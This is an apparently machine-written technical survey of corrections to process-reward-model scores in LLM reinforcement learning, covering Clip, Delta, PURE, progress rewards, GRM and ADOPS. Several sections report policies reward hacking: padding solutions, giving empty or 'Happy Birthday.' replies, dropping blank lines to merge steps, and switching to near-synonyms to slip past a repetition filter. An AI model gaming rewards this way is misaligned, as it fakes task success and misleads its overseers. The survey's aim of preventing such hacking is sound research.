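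A penalty that depends on how a response fails is more useful than doubling. Suppose the added rewards total 0 for the correct responses A and B, −0.1 for the wrong response C and −0.9 for the wrong response D. A and B still tie at 1 and the others stay below, so the optimal set is unchanged, but C, which went wrong only at the last step, now ranks above D. If every response in a group were wrong, GRPO could learn from such differences, but it would get no signal if the totals were equal.

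### Sorting responses by return

The condition is simpler for text because adding a given step to a response always produces the same new text, so the only randomness comes from the policy's choices. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when every response it writes has the highest possible return. Different optimal policies may write different correct responses, so all correct responses must have the same return. Every wrong response contains a step after which no correct answer is reachable, at the latest the final answer, so the second part of the condition requires wrong responses to have a lower return than correct ones.

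Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, apply this as a test to groups of responses that share a prompt. They compare each return with the highest in the group:

| | Return equals the highest in the group | Return below the highest in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | True positive | False negative |
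| Wrong response | False positive | True negative |

A *false positive* is a wrong response that receives the highest reward, and a *false negative* is a correct response that receives less than the highest reward. These terms describe how a reward ranks whole responses, which is separate from errors in step labels.

| Response | Final answer | Return, weight 1 | Class | Return, weight 0.1 | Class |
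|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 4 | False negative | 1.3 | True positive |
| B | correct | 2 | False negative | 1.1 | False negative |
| C | wrong | 5 | False positive | 0.5 | True negative |
| D | wrong | −2 | True negative | −0.2 | True negative |

At full weight, the raw scores put only response D in the right class. Lowering the weight to 0.1 fixes A and C, but B remains a false negative because its first step scored badly.

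The two kinds of error affect accuracy differently. At the lower weight, B's error does not reduce accuracy, because the response ranked above B is also correct. The policy only loses an incentive to keep writing B. At full weight, both false negatives rank below a wrong response, so a policy that maximises the return is always wrong. Counting false negatives is not enough to distinguish these cases.

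The test is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a group contains a correct response, either kind of error proves that the reward has changed the optimal set. Finding no errors is much weaker evidence that the set is unchanged, because training may later produce a padded response that wasn't in the group. If every response in a group is wrong, they all tie under the outcome reward, so a wrong response having the highest return isn't evidence of a problem.

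### What preservation does not promise

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. If the potential ends at zero, the reward-to-go of a step taken in state $s$ is the outcome reward minus $\Phi(s)$, so the potential acts as a baseline, as described earlier. It reduces noise if it is close to the policy's real chance of success, but a bad potential can add noise. If GRPO scores each response by its total return, the step scores have no effect, because they shift every total in the group by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

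Forbes and colleagues used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, to test earlier methods that guarantee the best policy stays the same. None of them beat an ordinary exploration bonus without this guarantee.

The more general condition doesn't guarantee good progress towards the optimum either, because it constrains only which responses have the highest return. Suppose the added rewards total 0 for A and B, 0.9 for C and −2 for D. The correct responses still tie for the highest return, so the test detects no errors. A policy that writes A 90 per cent of the time and D otherwise is right 90 per cent of the time and has an average return of 0.7. A policy that always writes C is never right but has an average return of 0.9. Training could therefore move from the first policy to the second, raising the return while accuracy fell to zero, and it might stop there.

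The penalty for drifting from the reference model makes this worse, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective still writes some wrong responses. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and applies to whole responses, that policy gives response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model writes A and C equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the outcome reward alone, the trained policy would write C about once for every 22,000 times it wrote A. With the added rewards above, it would write C about 37 times for every 100 times it wrote A. Adding a potential that ends at zero to the outcome reward would not change the ratio of C to A, because it would shift both returns equally.

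Practical training methods may also not add up rewards as the theorem assumes. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, rewards changes in an estimated potential but applies these rewards within GRPO's group normalisation. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue for the form of the reward and claims no guarantee for the whole procedure. In Kim and Yun's *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the potential is the chance that a partial proof can still become a valid one. Training became unstable when they added up rewards over the rest of the proof, so their method does not do this, and the potential terms never fully cancel.

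A correction that preserves the best policy preserves whichever policy is best under the outcome reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the verifier mistakenly accepted C's final answer, such a correction would keep C tied for best with A and B.

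## Clipping, differencing and taking the minimum of step scores

Summed step scores have no upper limit, and the simplest corrections impose one. Clip removes the reward for good steps and keeps a penalty for bad ones. Delta replaces each score with that score minus the next one, so most of the terms cancel in the sum. A third method keeps only the worst step's score. The table shows the returns of the four example responses under each correction, with a weight of 1 and a Clip threshold of 0.5.

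| Response | Final answer | Raw sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | correct | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | wrong | 5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| D | wrong | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

All three corrections rank A first, so C is no longer a false positive. B remains a false negative under all three because its faulty first step still counts against it, even though the response later corrects the mistake.

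### Clip

Gao and colleagues proposed Clip and Delta after training on raw scores had collapsed into padding. With a threshold $\eta$, Clip turns the step score $s_k$ into the reward

$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

Each step's reward is its score minus the threshold, capped at 0. In the example, a good step gets 0 and a bad step gets −1.5.

An extra step can only lower the return or leave it unchanged, so the policy no longer gains by padding its solutions. When Gao and colleagues added filler to a correct solution, its return under Clip fell as the filler grew longer.

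The penalties have no lower limit, however. B loses 1.5 for its first step and gains 1 for its answer, while a wrong response with no flagged steps would return 0. In a group that contained both of these responses but not A, the wrong one would be a false positive. A larger outcome reward makes this rarer. In Gao and colleagues' training runs, the reward for a correct answer was 5 and PRM scores lay between 0 and 1, so a correct response needed at least six flagged steps to fall below a wrong one with none. A long solution can easily have six if the threshold is high.

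Clip can also favor responses that make no attempt when the policy cannot yet solve a prompt. If every response is wrong, the highest possible return is 0, and any response without a flagged step gets it. A one-line reply that doesn't attempt the problem would therefore rank above C, which contains six steps of good reasoning.

### Delta

For a response with $K$ steps, Delta sets the rewards to

$$r_k=s_k-s_{k+1}\ \ (k<K-1),\qquad r_{K-1}=s_{K-1},\qquad r_K=0$$

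The last step's score drops out because, in Gao and colleagues' view, the outcome reward is enough to guide that step. The remaining scores cancel in pairs:

$$(s_1-s_2)+(s_2-s_3)+\dots+(s_{K-2}-s_{K-1})+s_{K-1}=s_1$$

The return is therefore the outcome reward plus the first step's score, however long the response is. C gets 1 for its opening and nothing for the five sound steps that follow. Its final mistake does not lower its return because Delta ignores the last score.

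This resembles potential-based shaping, where differences also cancel. Potential-based shaping leaves only the potential of the prompt, which the policy cannot influence, whereas Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the policy wrote. If the potential after step $k$ is $-s_k$, and the potentials of the prompt and the finished response are zero, the two differ only in the reward of $-s_1$ that potential-based shaping gives the first step. Delta omits that reward, so $s_1$ remains.

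Delta's bonus for a good opening cannot accumulate, but it can still change which response ranks first. Without A in the group, C would beat B by 1 to 0. Forbes and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives when they applied Delta to the VersaPRM dataset. Which errors are possible also depends on the weights. If a correct answer is worth 5 and scores lie between 0 and 1, every correct response returns at least 5 and every wrong one at most 1, so the only possible errors are false negatives among correct responses with weaker openings. Clip does not guarantee this separation, because its penalties grow with the number of flagged steps.

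The total does not fully describe what Delta does in training, because PPO can credit each step with its own reward-to-go. Gao and colleagues show that, at a weight of 1, this is

$$G_k=o+s_k\ \ (k<K),\qquad G_K=o$$

Delta credits each step except the last with the outcome and the step's own score. A step's reward normally depends only on the text up to that step, but Delta's reward for step $k$ also includes the score of step $k+1$. The reward-to-go of step $k+1$ excludes the reward for step $k$, so training pushes each of these steps towards a high score, even though only the first step's score affects the return.

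*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows that token credits can change the policy even when they sum to zero. For example, an update on a two-token response with credits of +1 and −1 can change the policy, but it would have no effect if both tokens were given the total of zero.

This also weakens Delta's protection against padding. Suppose the policy has finished reasoning and can either write the final answer or add "Step done." first. The return is the same either way if the answer is correct. But the final step has a reward-to-go of $o$, while the filler has $o$ plus its own score, so filler with a positive score gets more credit than the answer. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive because clipped scores are never positive.

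### What the trained models gained

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs with each correction separately and with both together. The table gives accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding and with random sampling.

| Reward used in training | Greedy (per cent) | Sampling (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome reward + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
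| Outcome reward + Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The corrections clearly prevent the collapse seen with raw scores, but whether the corrected scores add anything to the outcome reward is much less clear. Clip alone did slightly worse than the outcome reward with greedy decoding, and Delta alone gained 0.10 points, or five of the 5,000 test problems. Using both gained 0.86 points, which is close to the sampling error of a single figure, about 0.65 points. When Gao and colleagues trained on the outcome reward alone and varied only the batch size, greedy accuracy ranged from 29.00 to 30.66 per cent, a spread about twice as large as the gain from both corrections. They report no repeated runs for any setting.

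Their comparison across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters is more persuasive. Adding the twice-corrected scores to the outcome reward changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, with an average gain of 0.36. Sampled accuracy rose by 0.41 to 1.84 points, with an average gain of 1.24. It rose for all six models, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

In Gao and colleagues' results, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed the same for one model with the correction and fell from 83.40 to 83.22 per cent for another. They nevertheless write that the correction improved every measure on every model except one greedy score.

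### Valuing a response by its worst step

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, because one bad step can ruin an argument. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that training should follow the same rule. Their method, PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning), maximises the average of the lowest step score, $\min(s_1,\dots,s_K)$. In an earlier blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) also considered multiplying the scores, but a product does not work with negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long responses.

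They also make an argument against summation that doesn't involve padding, using a nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes. Adding up future scores gives the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps get negative credit. Two of them do so despite good PRM scores, because mistakes come later. Training on these credits teaches the policy to plan without ever solving the problem. With PURE's rule, all nine credits are negative, and the first incorrect step gets the largest penalty.

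If $w$ is the position of the worst step, PURE defines the reward-to-go from step $t$ as

$$G_t=\min(s_t,\dots,s_K)\ \text{ if } t\le w,\qquad G_t=0\ \text{ if } t>w$$

Taking the minimum gives every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one that step's score, because these steps led to it, and gives later steps zero, because they could not have prevented it. Unlike a sum of step scores, the value assigned to each step always stays within the PRM's range.

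Cheng and colleagues implement the rule without changing the rest of the training code. They multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then add up the results as usual:

$$r_k=\frac{e^{-s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\,s_k$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step and the sum becomes the minimum score. They use $T=0.1$, which makes C's rewards add up to −1.00. At $T=1$ the rewards would add up to −0.10, because the six good steps dilute the bad one. Padding can still help a little when the scores are close together. For example, a response with a single step scoring 0.5 has a total of 0.5, and at $T=0.1$, adding about 55 steps scoring 0.9 would raise that total to 0.7.

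Taking the minimum discards much of the information in the step scores. C and D both get a return of −1, although C came close to a solution. All seven steps of C get a reward-to-go of −1, so its six sound steps get no more credit than they would under an outcome reward. In B, the steps that repair the mistake come after the worst step and get only the outcome reward.

### PURE with and without outcome rewards

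Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and ran reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems. One set of runs used only outcome rewards, another used only step scores, and a third used step scores on every problem and outcome rewards on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training (per cent) | Outcome rewards only | Step scores only | Step scores + 10% outcome rewards |
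|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on outcome rewards, even though it used no reference answers during reinforcement learning. Runs with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a subset of MATH.

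The best result, 53.3 per cent, depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the model scored 82.5 per cent with mixed rewards and 60.0 per cent with outcome rewards alone. That gap of nine problems accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between the two averages. The smaller gain for Qwen2.5-7B is spread over four benchmarks, which makes it more convincing. All the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

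With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, with or without outcome rewards, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30 per cent, below the untrained model's 39.5 per cent. Taking the minimum delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In the run on step scores alone, the PRM reward rose sharply at step 270 while accuracy on the training problems fell. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw such reward hacking in every run that relied on step scores alone.

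They argue that this exploit works because the PRM scores each step from only the text so far, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not anything follows it. This explanation fits the run by Tiwari and colleagues that ended in a single introductory sentence.

Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems were enough to stop this. Cheng and colleagues report in the blog post that training then remained stable for 500 steps. The same policy answers all the problems, so giving empty replies presumably loses too much reward on those with known answers, even though it would still score well on the rest.

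Stability also depended on the balance between the rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, the verifier accepted no highly repetitive responses. At step 361, the verifier began to accept long, repetitive responses, and the policy learned to produce them within five updates. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses did not help much, because the policy switched to near-synonyms that the repetition measure did not detect.

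Another exploit arose in a version of PURE whose baseline, the average reward per step, penalised responses with more steps. The PRM treated a blank line as the boundary between steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and its whole solution counted as a single step. One such response gave the length of a triangle's median as √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length.

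Gadetsky and colleagues later used PURE to test their PRM trained without step labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored an average of 4 points higher across three benchmarks when trained with this PRM than with outcome rewards. But Qwen2.5-7B hacked both this PRM and a comparison PRM before training finished. In two of the runs with the comparison PRM alone, hacking began so quickly that they could not evaluate the models.

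*LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) argues that changing how step scores are combined does not constrain how they interact with whether the answer is correct. PURE's results support this, since without outcome rewards an empty reply can score as well as a perfect solution. If the PRM gives every step in both the same high score, no way of combining the scores can distinguish them.

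### Rewarding progress

Clip, Delta and PURE take the scores as given and change how they add up. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, change what the scores measure. A step earns reward for raising the chance of a correct final answer and loses reward for lowering it. They estimate this chance with a second policy, the *prover*, which completes the solution from each point. If $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the prover's chance of success after step $a$, and $V^\mu(s)$ its chance before the step, the progress is

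$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$$

A *process advantage verifier* is a model trained to predict this difference.

The chance of success alone would be a poor reward because it credits a step for the work before it. A step that lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 would earn more than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A strong prover makes this worse because it can succeed even after a useless step. When Setlur and colleagues used strong provers' chance of success as the reward, the policies learned only to rephrase the question.

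The choice of prover matters for progress rewards too. If the prover is the policy itself, the expected update is equivalent to training on the outcome reward alone. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one from almost nowhere, so neither can tell good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealised update, that the policy's improvement is at least proportional to

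$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(A^\mu)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[A^\mu A^\pi\big]$$

where $A^\pi$ is progress measured with the policy itself as prover. The first term is large when the prover separates the policy's possible steps clearly, and the second is negative when the two disagree about which steps are good. A prover can therefore be weaker than the policy and still improve it.

Their experiments support this. A prover based on Gemma 2B worked best for training both the 2B and the 9B model, even though both soon became stronger than the prover. For the 2B model, adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by about 7 points over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. For the 9B model, the gain is given as more than 7 points in the text but 6 in the caption to its training curve. These gains are much larger than those from Clip and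 Delta, but the models, training data and baselines all differ, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

In the four-response example, suppose the prover has a 0.5 chance of success from the prompt. C's six sound steps might raise the chance to 0.9, and its wrong answer would then lower it to 0, for a total of −0.5. B's mistake might lower the chance to 0.3, but the repair and the correct answer would bring it to 1, for a total of +0.5. If the chances are exact, the progress over any complete response adds up to

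$$\sum_k A^\mu_k=o-V^\mu(\text{prompt})$$

A and B both return 1.5, and C and D both return −0.5, so no errors remain. The effect is the same as adding the outcome reward twice, which is harmless.

In training, however, Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its expected outcome plus its own progress, rather than using this total. If they also included all later progress, the prover's estimates would act only as a baseline and give the policy no new direction. Leaving it out lets the prover guide the policy, but it also means that equal totals do not guarantee that the best policies stay the best. In practice, the verifier's predictions also contain errors, which may not cancel.

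Rewarding progress can also give a sparse signal. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards the change in average accuracy between adjacent steps, but finds that accuracy does not change at most steps, because a correct conclusion often depends on several steps together. It therefore looks a limited number of steps ahead for a significant change and passes a reduced share of the reward back.

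*SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up strict preservation because the outcome reward does not penalise verbose reasoning. It uses a potential $\Phi$ that measures confidence in reaching the answer, and a discount $\gamma_k$ that is lower for longer segments of reasoning. Each segment loses about $(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_k)$ compared with plain progress. This penalty is small early on, when confidence is low, and grows as confidence rises. A long correct response can therefore rank below a short one. That is a false negative by the test used here, though a developer who wants shorter solutions may accept it.

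## Corrections proved to preserve the best policy

Clip, Delta and PURE leave the correct response B ranked below A. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) and Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) make A and B tie and put both wrong responses below them. GRM makes the step scores in each response cancel out. ADOPS adjusts a response's total only where the step scores would change which responses are best.

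Forbes and colleagues adapted both methods to language models in a three-page extended abstract in 2026. They say they have proved both methods safe, but the abstract contains no proofs, and a longer version does not appear to have come out by October 2026. A few lines of arithmetic confirm both claims for whole responses, but the GRM claim can fail when training credits each step separately.

### Subtracting exploration bonuses

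Both methods began as fixes for exploration bonuses in games. An agent that earns a reward only at a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so developers add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. These bonuses can also lead to reward hacking. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, cite an agent that kept watching a screen of flashing random images because it could never predict the next one.

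Their first remedy pays the bonuses as usual and subtracts the whole total at the last step. GRM generalises this with a *matching function* $m_{t,i}$, the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the method subtracts at step $t$. If $F_t$ is the original bonus and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the corrected bonus is

$$F'_t=F_t-\sum_{i\le t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i$$

The factor $\gamma^{\,i-t}$ enlarges late subtractions, because discounting would otherwise make them count for less than the bonuses they cancel.

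Forbes and colleagues prove that the corrected bonuses leave the set of optimal policies unchanged under three conditions. First, the shares for each bonus must add up to 1, so that the method subtracts every bonus exactly once. Second, the method must not subtract a bonus before the agent has earned it, so $m_{t,i}=0$ whenever $i>t$. Third, the original bonus must not depend on the agent's later actions. They also prove that GRM covers every potential-based reward that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

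They tested GRM on a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a corner within 640 steps. The bonus for a position shrank with each visit but never reached zero, so the agent could gain from stalling, for example by turning left and right on the spot. The table gives results for the largest bonus they tried.

| Reward | Average steps per episode after training |
|---|---|
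| Goal only | 634.8 |
| Goal + raw bonus | 62.0 |
| Goal + bonus, total subtracted at the last step | 634.7 |
| The same, with the average bonus removed first | 51.2 |
| Goal + bonus, each subtracted 10 steps later | 37.6 |
| Goal + bonus, each subtracted 1 step later | 35.7 |

The last four rewards have the same optimal policies, but the agent learned almost nothing from one of them. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a large deduction at the end makes late states, including the goal, look bad to the agent. Removing the average bonus first makes the final deduction smaller. Results also varied with small changes in the settings. With a slightly smaller bonus, subtracting each bonus one step later also failed, unless the average was removed first.

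Forbes and colleagues chose this delay so that the agent would follow the bonuses for a while before learning that they never affect the final return.

### From GRM to ADOPS

Delayed subtraction becomes impractical in long games. At a discount factor of 0.995, cancelling a bonus 640 steps later requires a deduction about 25 times as large. At 0.99 and a delay of about 4,350 steps, the factor is $10^{19}$. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered end penalties of about that size in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

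In this game, GRM and PIES were among the methods that did not beat random network distillation, an ordinary exploration bonus that is larger when a predictor network does badly on what the agent sees. PIES preserves the best policy by gradually reducing the bonus to zero during training. ADOPES, a variant of ADOPS, gave the best results.

ADOPS relies on the more general condition described earlier, that optimal actions tie and all others stay below them, so bonuses no longer have to total the same whatever the agent does. The original version checks this condition with value models that estimate the future game score and the future bonuses. ADOPS raises the reward of an optimal action if the bonuses leave it behind, and lowers the reward of any other action that the bonuses would let catch up. The proof assumes a stable policy, but the policy and the estimates keep changing during training,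 so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes ADOPS as an online correction.

Both methods are simpler for language models. The discount factor is 1, so late subtractions no longer grow. Adding a given step always produces the same text, and the developer has the finished response and its outcome, so Forbes and colleagues can replace the value models with the actual totals.

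### Subtracting the mean step score

Their version of GRM subtracts a response's mean step score from each of its steps. For a response with $K$ steps,

$$s'_k=s_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j$$

The corrected scores always add up to zero because the formula subtracts one $K$th of the total $K$ times. The return therefore equals the outcome reward.

| Response | Final answer | Mean step score | Corrected step scores | Return |
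|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | correct | 0.33 | −1.33, +0.67, +0.67 | 1 |
| C | wrong | 0.71 | +0.29 six times, then −1.71 | 0 |
| D | wrong | −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

For whole responses, this is all the proof that GRM needs.

But the corrected PRM scores no longer show whether one response is better than another. The PRM gave every step of A the highest score and every step of D the lowest, yet every corrected score for both is zero. The corrected scores can only spread credit among the steps within a response, as in B and C, where they single out the faulty step.

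Standard GRPO ignores even that. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on adding step-level supervision to GRPO, points out that GRPO gives the whole response a single reward, which is just the outcome reward when the scores are mean-subtracted.

GRM can therefore affect training only if the algorithm credits steps separately.

### When the last step gets the wrong credit

Cheng and colleagues describe the reward-to-go (the sum of future rewards) as the canonical way to credit a step. This method assumes that a step cannot influence earlier rewards. Subtracting the mean breaks that assumption because the mean includes the scores of later steps, so a step changes the corrected scores of the steps before it.

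The following example of the effect is not from Forbes and colleagues, whose abstract describes testing only whole returns. Suppose a policy has written three steps that each score +1 and can now finish in one of two ways. The PRM wrongly gives −1 to the correct ending and +1 to the incorrect one.

| | Correct ending | Wrong ending |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |
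| Corrected step scores | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Return | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-to-go of the last step | −0.5 | 0 |

The returns are in the right order, but the credits for the last step are not, so REINFORCE with reward-to-go would move probability from the correct ending to the wrong one. The last step lowered the mean, which raised the corrected scores of the first three steps from 0 to 0.5 each. The last step's reward-to-go doesn't include those 1.5 points because it doesn't count earlier steps.

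The same calculation works at any point in a response. If the $p$ earlier steps have an average score of $\bar{s}$ and the $m$ remaining steps an average of $\bar{x}$, the reward-to-go is

$$G=o+\frac{pm}{p+m}\,(\bar{x}-\bar{s})$$

The second term can easily exceed the outcome reward in a long response. For example, if PRM scores range from 0 to 1 and a policy has written ten steps with an average score of 0.5, a correct continuation of ten steps averaging 0.6 gets a reward-to-go of 1.5, but a wrong continuation of ten steps averaging 0.9 gets 2.

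Accurate step labels do not rule this out. After three good steps, a continuation that makes two mistakes, repairs them and reaches the right answer has scores of −1, −1 and +1, for a reward-to-go of −1. A continuation with three more good steps and a wrong last step gets a higher reward-to-go, about −0.86.

The original conditions for GRM explain the failure. Subtracting the mean amounts to setting $m_{t,i}=1/K$ for every pair of steps. The shares add up to 1, but the method subtracts part of a score before the policy has received it. Forbes and colleagues write that their new version drops one of the conditions about future actions and still preserves the best policy, which is true if the algorithm credits the whole return. Their 2024 proof covered each step separately, and it needed the condition to show that the correction remaining at any step does not depend on the action taken there.

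Subtracting the total at the end, as in the first version of GRM, would restore the correct order. In the example, the last step's reward-to-go would be −2 for the correct ending and −3 for the wrong one. But each step's own score would then cancel out of its reward-to-go, leaving only the baseline effect described earlier. With reward-to-go credit, subtracting the mean can guide the choice of steps only because it breaks the condition, and it can also guide the policy in the wrong direction.

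*T2SPO* (2026), a method for training agents, makes a similar trade. It rewards each move for reducing the estimated distance to the goal. The shaping theorem requires a potential of zero at the end even if the attempt failed, so an agent that stopped with an estimated four steps to go would gain four points just for stopping. *T2SPO* instead gives no process reward for the last move of a failed attempt. It also rescales the rewards and withholds them on some turns, and the paper states that the usual guarantee does not cover the full procedure.

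### Limiting how far credit can move

*CASI* (2026), a method for training search agents, spreads credit within a response without adding up future scores. It subtracts the response's mean step credit from each step's credit, limits the size of the resulting adjustments and adds them to the response's advantage. As with Delta, credits that sum to zero can still change the policy.

A limit on the adjustments can also keep a step's credit from changing sign. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the response's advantage by a separate weight for each step. The weights average 1 and must stay within a set distance of 1. If that distance is 0.5 and the correct response in the last example has an advantage of +1, its badly scored ending still gets at least +0.5. A good step in a wrong response still gets negative credit, but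 closer to zero.

*SketchVL* (2026), a model for reading charts, also prevents steps from getting negative credit in a response with a positive advantage, or positive credit in one with a negative advantage. It compares each step's score with the response's average, weighted by step length, and clips the resulting adjustments to stay within this limit. The adjustments sum to zero before clipping, but not necessarily afterwards.

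These limits prevent the reversal in the example, but they also reduce the PRM's influence. The outcome reward still determines which responses training favours. If every response in a group fails, every advantage is zero and remains zero whatever the weight.

### A floor for correct responses and a ceiling for wrong ones

ADOPS keeps some of the differences between responses. Let $S$ be the sum of a response's step scores from a given point onward. Let $S^*$ be the highest such sum among correct responses from the same point, or 0 if that is higher. In this notation, the correction that Forbes and colleagues add is

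$$\min(0,\ 1+S^*-S-\varepsilon)\quad\text{if the answer is wrong}$$

$$\max(0,\ S^*-S)\quad\text{if the answer is correct}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The second line is a floor that raises every correct response to the step-score total of the best correct one. The first is a ceiling that keeps every wrong response at least $\varepsilon$ below the correct ones, and the 1 in it stands for the outcome reward that a wrong response does not get.

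Applied once, at the first step, the formula gives these returns. The best correct total is A's, so $S^*=3$.

| Response | Final answer | Step-score total | Correction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | correct | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| C | wrong | 5 | $-1-\varepsilon$ | $4-\varepsilon$ |
| D | wrong | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Every correct response returns $1+S^*$ and every wrong one returns at most $1+S^*-\varepsilon$, which is all the general condition requires. C still ranks far above D, which preserves the PRM's assessment that C came closer to a solution.

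If $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the GRPO advantages are +0.58 for A, B and C, and −1.73 for D. Training therefore reinforces C as much as the correct responses, although C's answer is wrong. In this group, C's advantage becomes negative only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2. Forbes and colleagues give no value for $\varepsilon$.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model weakens the guarantee here too. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a policy that initially wrote A and C equally often would end up writing C about 90 times for every 100 times it wrote A.

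When every response in a group is wrong, there is no total from a correct response to compare with. If $S^*$ is 0 in that case, the ceiling is $1-\varepsilon$. C gets the ceiling and D gets −2, which gives GRPO a training signal, whereas GRM would give it none. But any wrong response with a total of at least 1 reaches the ceiling, so a single harmless sentence that scores +1 would tie with C's six steps of sound reasoning.

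### Estimating the best correct total

The formula requires the highest step-score total among all correct responses, including those the policy has never generated. A developer has to estimate it from a sample, and the sample maximum is usually too low.

Suppose the developer has seen only B and so sets $S^*$ to 1. B returns 2 and C returns just under 2. If the policy later writes A and the estimate stays at 1, A returns 4 while B still returns 2, so B becomes a false negative. C remains below both. A low estimate lowers both the floor for correct responses and the ceiling for wrong ones, so it can break ties between correct responses but can't give a wrong response the highest return.

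This holds only while all the responses being compared share one estimate. If $S^*$ rises from 1 to 3 during training, C's return rises from just under 2 to just under 4, which is more than B got under the old estimate. GRPO avoids this problem if it uses a single estimate for each group, because it compares responses only within the group. An algorithm that also learns from older returns could wrongly rank C above B.

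Estimates that are too high do less harm. With $S^*=10$, A and B both return 11, C returns 5 and D returns −2, so the best policies are unchanged. C's GRPO advantage falls from +0.58 to −0.23. Raising the estimate further brings the advantages closer to those of the outcome reward alone, so the step scores matter less. If scores cannot exceed 1, the maximum number of steps is a safe upper bound on $S^*$. A developer could therefore use this bound instead of estimating $S^*$, but the PRM would have less influence.

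*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives every correct response at least a set base reward and every wrong one at most zero, before any penalty for bad formatting. This requires no estimate of the best total. Correct responses can earn different amounts above the base, but wrong responses differ only in their formatting penalties, so a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt with the same penalty. The paper's comparison leaves out the formatting penalty, but a penalty larger than the base reward could put a correct response below a well-formatted wrong one.

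### Applying ADOPS at every step

The returns above come from applying the correction once, at the first step. If the algorithm credits steps by their reward-to-go, later steps keep their raw scores. In the example with two endings, the last step would get 0 for the correct ending and +1 for the wrong one. GRM also favors the wrong ending at this step, but by a smaller margin.

Forbes and colleagues define the correction for any point in a response, so a developer can apply it at every step. At the last step of the example, the correction raises the correct ending's reward-to-go to 1 and lowers the wrong ending's to $1-\varepsilon$, so the correct ending now ranks higher.

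Corrections at several steps can overlap, though. Suppose two correct responses share a first step that scores +1, and their second steps score +1 and −1. If the formula uses raw scores, it adds 2 points to the weaker response at the first step to match the other's total, and 2 more at the second step for the same shortfall. The weaker response then has a return of 5 and the stronger one has 3, so they no longer tie. Correcting the last step first, then using the corrected total for the rest of the response at each earlier step, gives both a return of 3. The abstract's formula does not specify this order, and an implementation that credits individual steps would have to settle this before relying on the guarantee.

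## Counting the false positives and false negatives

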